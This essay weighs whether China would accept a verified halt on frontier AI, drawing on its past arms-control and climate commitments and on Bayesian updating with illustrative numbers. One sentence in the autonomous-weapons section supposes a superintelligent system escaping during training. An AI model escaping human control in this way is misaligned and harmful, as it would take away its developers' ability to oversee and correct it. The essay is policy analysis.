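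In November 2014 Xi Jinping announced with Barack Obama that Chinese emissions would peak around 2030, and in September 2025 he promised the country's first absolute cut, of 7 to 10 per cent below the peak by 2035. But China set both targets itself, and the climate treaty changed more to fit China's position than China did to accept a binding cap.

The Kigali Amendment caps the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), potent greenhouse gases found in refrigerators and air conditioners. China, the world's largest producer, must cut its use of them by 80 per cent from 2020–22 levels by 2045, according to Cool Coalition's *China joins Kigali signees* (2021).

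China had resisted proposals to control HFCs through an amendment to the Montreal Protocol before Obama and Xi agreed in 2013 to work toward one. Governments adopted the amendment on 15 October 2016. China deposited its acceptance on 17 June 2021, and the amendment took effect for China, excluding Hong Kong, on 15 September 2021 (United Nations, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 2021). *China Gives a Cool Boost to Effort to Reduce Global Warming*, by the American environmental group NRDC, calls dialogue between the United States and China a key ingredient in the amendment's success.

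On 16 April 2021, Xi announced in a video summit with the leaders of France and Germany that China would accept the amendment (IGSD's *China Announces Plans for Domestic Regulatory and Policy Action on HFCs* (2021)). Cool Coalition instead links the pledge to meetings with the United States. In this case China bound itself before the United States, which did not ratify the amendment until October 2022.

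The terms of the Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), made it easier for China to accept. Rich countries had to start cutting in 2019, while China only had to freeze its production and use in 2024 and make its first cut in 2029. An international fund pays developing countries to switch to other gases. Negotiators also based China's allowance partly on its output in 2020–22, several years after they agreed on the text, so its industry had time to grow first.

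### Autonomous weapons

China's position on autonomous weapons is the closest precedent for its statements on AI because the technology overlaps and the wording is similar. It is also the one where a hasty reader would most overestimate what China had offered.

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a convention on inhumane conventional weapons. In December 2016 China said there that it supported a legally binding protocol on the use of these weapons, and suggested the protocol on blinding lasers as a model (Lawfare). That protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people but not their development, so the model China chose left development unrestricted from the start.

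In its next position paper, in April 2018, China no longer supported a new protocol and mentioned only how general legal norms might apply. Yet a few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced its desire to "negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It stressed that the ban was "limited to use only", according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS. When campaigners asked for details, the delegation confirmed that it supported a ban on use but not on development or production (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018). On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

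The contest was consistent with the proposal, because a ban on use alone would let China and its rivals design such weapons, test them and keep thousands in storage. Each side would have only the other's promise not to use them in a war. For superintelligence, a ban on use alone would come too late if a system escaped during training.

The definition of the weapons narrowed the proposal further. China's 2018 paper gave five characteristics:

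- The weapon is lethal.
- It carries out its whole task without human intervention.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the target or the circumstances.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, adding an off switch to a weapon would exempt it. A drone that picks its own targets but attacks only tanks would also be exempt. China was offering to give up a weapon that few armies would want, because it might attack their own troops and they could not call it back.

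Chinese delegates disagree that the definition is narrow. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, quotes a study based on interviews with them, which found that they thought weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries like the United States. If they believed that, they may have seen the ban as a limit on the United States. But according to the post, drones with autonomous targeting already exist, and the definition would not cover most of them.

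China kept to this approach in later papers. China (2022) argued that talks should focus on weapons with "autonomous killing capabilities", because a wider discussion would make agreement harder. It also separated "unacceptable" weapons, which have the five characteristics, from "acceptable" ones, which people can suspend at any time. It asked countries to balance humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defense development", wording that protects the activity a ban on development would stop.

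China's votes at the UN General Assembly do not suggest that it is eager for a ban on autonomous weapons. It reportedly abstained in 2023 on the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and it abstained on another in December 2025. Its vote on the 2024 resolution is less certain. China may prefer to keep the subject in Geneva, where decisions need consensus, as it has in its dealings with other forums. In describing its record, China (2025) stresses its "responsible and constructive approach" and the position papers it has submitted.

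Almost ten years after China first supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, none exists. Other states bear more of the blame than China. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reports that France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law in the 2018 talks. Their refusal also meant that China never had to put its offer into a treaty.

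China could sincerely call for a ban on uncontrollable AI without restricting any laboratory, if the ban covered only systems that nobody could possibly switch off.

### What came before acceptance

| Case | What China had said | What it accepted | Time between | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968: a collusion between the superpowers | Membership, March 1992 | 24 years | Superpowers cut arms, most developing countries joined, China was isolated after 1989 |
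| Nuclear test ban | 1993: supports a treaty, will test until it is in force | Signature, September 1996; no ratification | 3 years | China finished its last tests and dropped its conditions |
| Autonomous weapons | 2016: supports a binding protocol on use | Nothing binding | Nearly 10 years so far | China spelled out a narrow definition; other powers refused to negotiate |
| Greenhouse gases | 2009: no binding cap | A duty to set and report its own target, September 2016 | Nearly 7 years | Negotiators gave up on binding caps |
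| Refrigerant gases | 2013: will work toward a deal | A binding phase-down, June 2021 | 8 years | Rich countries agreed to cut first, and China got more time |

Hostile Chinese statements about arms control poorly predicted whether China would later accept binding commitments. *People's Daily* coverage in 1968 suggested that China would never join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it joined in 1992. The harsh Chinese articles about American calls to slow AI therefore don't rule out China accepting a binding limit later.

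Broad support for a ban was also a poor guide to whether China would accept binding limits. In its 1996 statement, China said it had always stood for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. It has held that position for decades while keeping its own weapons, and could do so indefinitely, because it also expects the countries with far larger arsenals to cut theirs.

Specific announcements from the top of the government were the best predictors of binding commitments. Li Peng's announcement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty came seven months before China joined it. China announced its 1996 nuclear testing moratorium eight weeks before it signed the test ban treaty, and Xi made his promise on HFCs two months before China formally accepted the Kigali Amendment. Each announcement named a particular treaty. The 2018 call on autonomous weapons, by contrast, came from a delegation,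 and there was no draft treaty to sign.

These announcements are of limited use for prediction, though, because Beijing had already decided by then. Predicting a change years ahead would have required earlier signs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a few. China first took on smaller obligations and sent observers to a meeting of the treaty while still criticising it. In spring 1990 Colonel Zou Yunhua, a prominent arms control expert in the Chinese military, published an article, quoted at length by Medeiros, that called the treaty the pillar of efforts against nuclear proliferation, despite its defects. A similar article by a Chinese officer in favour of a ceiling on AI training would be stronger evidence that China might accept binding limits than another general warning about loss of control.

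### Why China turned to treaties

Scholars explain these changes in several ways, and the explanations point to different conclusions about AI.

One explanation is that China wanted to improve its image and end its diplomatic isolation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. France announced in June 1991 that it would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have left China as the only declared nuclear power outside the treaty. Li Peng then told Toshiki Kaifu, the Japanese prime minister and the first G7 leader to visit China since 1989, that China had decided to join. Japan provided about 70 per cent of China's development aid. Medeiros thinks the French announcement affected the timing of China's decision more than the decision itself.

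In *Social States*, Johnston studies how contact with others changed Chinese diplomats between 1980 and 2000. He distinguishes mimicking, when newcomers copy what everyone else does; social influence, when they seek praise or avoid shame; and persuasion, when they change their minds. He concludes that growing contact in security institutions led Chinese officials to accept more commitments that constrained China. The test ban fits social influence well. China had little to gain militarily from stopping tests, but it would have looked bad if it had wrecked a treaty most of the world wanted.

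With AI, concern for image could work against a limit, since many of the developing countries that Beijing courts want more of the technology.

Another explanation is that Chinese officials changed their views as they learned more about arms control. Over the 1980s, a community of arms control specialists formed in China, and they came to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger to China too, particularly if Japan or Taiwan built them. In *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, the state broadcaster CGTN similarly says that China came to realise the treaty was good for peace and development. This is weak evidence, because a government that had joined for the sake of its image would later say the same. Zou's article is better evidence, because she wrote it before China joined.

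American pressure is the third candidate. In *Reluctant Restraint*, Medeiros gives American diplomacy "a significant and enduring role" in China's turn toward non-proliferation. His earlier thesis shows that American officials had the most influence on what China promised about its exports, and less on its decision to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Offers worked better than threats. The prospect of buying American reactors helped bring China's first non-proliferation pledges in the early 1980s, and hopes of better relations brought much broader ones in 1996 and 1997. Threats of sanctions between 1990 and 1996 had limited results, and American missile defence plans pushed China away from arms control. This is some evidence against McGuire's case for maximum pressure through chip controls.

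The least flattering explanation is that China accepts a limit once it has what it needs, though this can only be part of the reason. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty with an arsenal that the treaty let it keep, and it stopped testing when it judged its force "capable and effective". Having enough weapons meant that China gave up little by accepting these limits. But it had nuclear weapons for 27 years before it joined the treaty, so something else must also have made joining attractive.

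Still, this explanation matters most for a halt. A nuclear force can be good enough to deter an attack even when the enemy's is much larger, which is why China could accept stopping at 45 tests. It is hard to say what would count as enough AI. A government that wants AI for economic growth, and that has told its officials to "win superiority", may never be content to stop.

### How much the cases can tell us about AI

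The five cases were chosen because they are well known, so they are not a representative sample, and a different choice would change the result. China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and ratified it in 1997. The convention bans members from developing chemical weapons and requires them to open their factories to inspectors, so China has accepted a binding ban on development with foreign inspection at least once. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines would count the other way, since China has never joined it.

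None of the five cases concerned a technology that Beijing saw as central to its growth. Nuclear tests earned no money, and factories could replace one refrigerant with another. The closest case was greenhouse gases, because China's industry ran on coal. China accepted reporting duties and set its own targets for them, but it did not accept a binding cap.

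## How far the statements should change an estimate

China's record on arms control and climate is too short, and too unlike AI, to give a probability that Beijing would accept a halt. People who argue about the official statements usually have a probability in mind anyway, but rarely say what it is. Writing it down lets them check how much a particular statement should change it.

In 1969 the CIA tried weighing evidence one event at a time on another question about China, whether the Soviet Union would attack it. That August, during the border conflict between the two countries, six senior analysts estimated the chance of an attack in September. Fisk reports in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* that their answers ranged from 20% to 85%, and it was hard to tell why they differed so much. So each week the organisers asked them how likely particular events were if an attack was coming, and how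 likely if it wasn't. The answers showed that one analyst thought the Soviet premier's visit to Beijing was irrelevant, while another saw it as strong evidence against war.

No attack came. For five of the six analysts, the probabilities calculated from their answers were lower than their direct estimates, and so closer to the truth. The exception was the analyst who had started at 85%. Fisk valued the method as a way to keep track of where people disagree, and did not claim that it always forecasts better. It can be used the same way for China's statements on AI.

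### The calculation

The hypothesis is that Beijing would accept a verified, reciprocal halt, the top step of the ladder, if Washington seriously offered one. The hypothesis leaves out third countries, so the halt it describes may be easier to accept than a real agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, a deal between the United States and China would last only until the next developer caught up, probably a couple of years.

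The starting estimate of 10% is an assumption. In June 2026, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. That forecast doesn't confirm the estimate, because such an agreement also needs Washington's consent and could be much weaker than a halt. An older Metaculus question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), covers any treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development. In July 2025, forecasters put the chance of that at 19% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Because the probability depends on what counts as an agreement, any estimate should specify the outcome it refers to.

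Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating an estimate, which Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, writes as R = PL. P is the odds of a hypothesis before the new evidence, and R is the odds after it. L is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

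All the inputs in this table are invented, and the last row describes something that has not happened.

| Evidence | Probability if Beijing would accept | Probability if it would not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 10% |
| General warning about AI risk | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 11% |
| Hostile reply to a call for a slowdown | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 6% |
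| Costly signal (hypothetical) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 38% |

For the first step, 0.111 × 1.12 gives odds of 0.124, which is a probability of 0.124 ÷ 1.124, or 11%. The warning hardly changes the estimate because Beijing would probably have issued it even with no interest in a halt. In March 2026, for example, a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson warned of "technological runaway" and said the dystopia in *The Terminator* could come true (TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*). He was criticising the American military's use of AI, which Beijing had reason to do whatever its view of a halt.

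The second step is more open to dispute. Using 0.4 means assuming that a willing government would more likely than not have answered the September 2026 calls warmly or with a counter-offer. But the main proposal would have kept China behind, and a willing government would also have resented that. With 0.7 instead of 0.4, the estimate ends up at about 10%, almost unchanged by the reply.

The third step might be a decision to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. This would raise the estimate much more than the other two steps, because a government that meant to refuse a halt would rarely do it.

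### Twenty warnings are not twenty pieces of evidence

The easiest mistake to make is to count every warning as separate evidence. Multiplying the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.85 for each of twenty warnings raises them about ninefold, which takes the estimated probability that China will accept a halt from 10% to 51%. A reader who collected enough quotations could wrongly conclude in this way that China will probably accept one.

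The arithmetic is correct only if the warnings are independent, and China's mostly aren't. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, describes the Party's use of fixed formulas called *tifa* (提法), which leaders announce and officials repeat word for word to show loyalty. A formula's importance doesn't depend on how often it appears in a speech or report. When a spokesperson repeats Xi's words about keeping AI under human control, the repetition shows that the formula is still in force, but it doesn't reflect a second decision. Fisk's organisers had to guard against the same kind of double counting. In his illustration, one analyst lists a Soviet diplomatic probe and another lists contacts between American and Soviet officials about war. Both mean the same event, so it should count only once.

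In experiments, Enke and Zimmermann found that many people double-count signals that share a source, so their beliefs change too much when others retell the same story (*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, 2019).

Even twenty independent warnings would not justify an estimate of 51%. Zlotnick calls "Beijing would refuse" a catch-all hypothesis because it covers several different kinds of government. Suppose there is an even chance that a refusing government fears AI but trusts its own safeguards, and so would issue a warning with probability 0.95. Otherwise it only wants goodwill or partners, and would issue one with probability 0.75. The average is the 0.85 in the table. More warnings make the second kind of government less plausible, but they aren't evidence against the first kind, which warns just as often as a government that would accept a halt. Any number of warnings can therefore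 at most double the odds, from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a probability of 18%.

New wording is a better reason to change an estimate than repeated wording. Xi's first known use of "loss of control" specifically about AI was new information, as was the *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion. Readers will probably find it hard to weigh statements correctly. The experiments in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) suggest that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. Readers may react more to a speech about saving humanity than to a clause about access to data centres, even though the clause is stronger evidence.

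Statements also become weaker evidence as they age. Zlotnick gives the example of Soviet leaders' public assurances in the summer of 1962 that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who fully believed these assurances should not have treated them as permanent, because governments make new decisions. For the same reason, what China endorsed in 2023 is weaker evidence of what it would accept in 2027 than of what it would have accepted at the time.

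### Which inputs the three readings would dispute

A reader can put other numbers into the same formula. The table below gives inputs that a supporter of each reading might choose, which are also invented but follow from the arguments for that reading. Where a cell has two probabilities, the first assumes that Beijing would accept a halt and the second that it would not.

| Input | Readiness for limits | Global South | Cheap talk |
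|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 30% | 5% | 3% |
| General warning | 0.95 and 0.60 | 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.95 and 0.95 |
| Hostile reply | 0.75 and 0.80 | 0.40 and 0.90 | 0.40 and 0.80 |
| Ratio for a costly signal | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Estimate after the warning and the reply | 39% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Estimate after a costly signal too | 86% | 21% | 4% |

Supporters of the first reading would say that a government that didn't really fear AI would often not warn about it, and that the American terms explain the hostile reply. On the Global South reading, a government that has promised AI to developing countries would object to almost any slowdown, so a hostile reply was nearly certain unless Beijing was unusually keen on a halt. The initial estimate of Beijing's willingness to accept limits would also be lower on this reading, because a halt would disappoint its partners.

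A reader who regards official statements as cheap talk thinks China is equally likely to issue a warning about AI risk whether or not it would accept binding limits. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the warning should not change the reader's estimate. Such a reader also doubts costly signals because, as Patell and Guest argue, a state that planned to cheat might send them too.

Most of the gap between 39% and 1.5% comes from the starting estimates. If all three began at 10% and kept their other inputs, their estimates would be 14%, 5% and 5% after the warning and the reply. People who argue about what Xi meant in Shanghai may therefore be disagreeing about what the Chinese government was like before he spoke, which another close reading of the speech will not settle.

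### Misreadings that spoil the inputs

The formula doesn't help someone who has misread the evidence, for example by quoting only half a sentence. At the White House in September 2026, Xi said that AI development should always be under human control. In the same sentence, as quoted in DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, he said the two countries had the "capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good". Without that half, he seems to be asking for restraint, and a reader will underestimate how easily a government set on building AI could have said it. Wang notes that the Party's formulations often join two competing priorities and insist on pursuing both, so quoting only one misrepresents the policy.

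Readers also mistake a scientist or a newspaper for the state. Zeng Yi's remark that it would be "better to slow down a bit" appeared in *China Daily*, but he was not speaking for the government. Suppose a reader took it as official policy and judged it four times as likely to come from a government that would accept a halt as from one that would not. The reader's estimate that China would accept a halt would rise from 10% to 31% because of one researcher's remark. Even the Party's own newspaper can be misleading. Wang cites a 1975 CIA assessment which found that the paper had been known to print two articles with opposite views on the same subject in the same issue.

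Another error is to read "controllable" as "limited", because Xi used the word in a speech to the Politburo about winning superiority in AI. "Reciprocity" can be misread in a similar way. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the spokesperson Guo Jiakun described respect, fairness and reciprocity as the basis for the AI dialogue. He was describing how the two governments should treat each other, and did not propose that both accept the same limit.

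Treating a readout as an agreement is probably the easiest error, because journalists often make it before their readers do. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) opens by reporting as fact that Trump and Xi agreed on this in Shenzhen. The source is Bessent's television interview, and the Xinhua account later in the article has only Xi's own call for human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* makes the same error with the Chinese readout, citing it for a pledge by both countries to cooperate more on AI.

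The same thing happened on a smaller matter in September, when Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" calling AI "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Zlotnick advises analysts to allow for the chance that a report is inaccurate, which moves its likelihood ratio toward 1. He also warns that people judge a report's accuracy partly by whether it fits what they already believe. Those who hope for a halt will tend to find Bessent more convincing than they should.

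The last error is to mistake silence or reluctance for refusal. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes "months of reported resistance" before Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that year that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. An observer who took that resistance as a Chinese "no" would have been wrong. In its own account of the meeting, the Chinese foreign ministry says both leaders confirmed the point. The episode is a reason to give silence little weight, but because the promise was an easy one, it does little to suggest that China would agree to a halt.

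### Acts that would tell the readings apart

The next table lists actions Beijing might take. The ratios are again illustrative, and the fourth column starts from the 6% that the first two steps produced.

| Future act | Which reading it supports | Ratio | 6% would become | What would weaken the inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a familiar warning | None | 1 | 6% | |
| Withholds its most capable open models and cites loss of control | Readiness, against Global South | 1.5 | 9% | Signs that it wants to protect trade secrets |
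| Makes laboratories report serious incidents and shares the reports with Washington | Readiness, against cheap talk | 2 | 11% | A vague definition of "serious" |
| Names a threshold at which development should stop | Readiness | 3 | 16% | A threshold far beyond current systems |
| Passes a law that lets regulators stop dangerous training in China | Readiness, against cheap talk | 3 | 16% | Exemptions for the army or for internal use |
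| Proposes the same limit for China and the United States | Readiness | 4 | 20% | Near-certainty that Washington will refuse |
| Accepts foreign inspection of its own data centres | Readiness, strongly | 10 | 38% | Inspectors who see only sites that China selects |
| Refuses to discuss an American offer outside the UN | Global South or cheap talk | 0.5 | 3% | A Chinese proposal for the same limit at the UN |
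| Rejects a symmetrical American offer without a counter-offer | Global South or cheap talk, strongly | 0.1 | Under 1% | Good reason to think America would cheat |

These ratios should not all be multiplied together. If China proposed an equal limit with a threshold and inspections, multiplying by 3 × 4 × 10 would raise a 6% estimate to 88%, but much of that increase would come from counting the same decision three times, as with the twenty warnings.

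Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would need to require major companies to report serious incidents before they could notify each other of them. They would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough. A Chinese reporting rule would therefore be an early sign that Beijing means the new incident channel to work, though a government can report accidents faithfully and still refuse to stop building AI systems.

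Chinese support for inspections is much weaker evidence if the inspections would fall mostly on the other side. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical crisis in which the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips and China threatens war over an American breakthrough. The two then agree on monitoring that falls mostly on the United States. Almost any Chinese government would accept that deal, so acceptance would be weak evidence that it would open its own data centres.

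A law binding Chinese developers would show that Beijing was willing to slow its own companies for the sake of safety. Its ratio is well below the one for inspection because such a law would not show that Beijing would let foreigners check compliance.

If China rejected a symmetrical offer, that would be as strong a sign against its willingness to halt as accepting inspection would be in favor, because such an offer comes closest to testing that willingness directly. But the reasons it gave would matter. Trump claimed in September that America was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", CBS News reported. If Chinese leaders believed him, they could object that an equal ceiling at today's frontier would lock in that lead, and ask for a higher one that they could still reach. Such a counter-offer would be mildly encouraging. A flat refusal would be much harder to reconcile with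 willingness to halt. Only Washington can make the offer, though, and Trump told reporters on the same occasion that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes".
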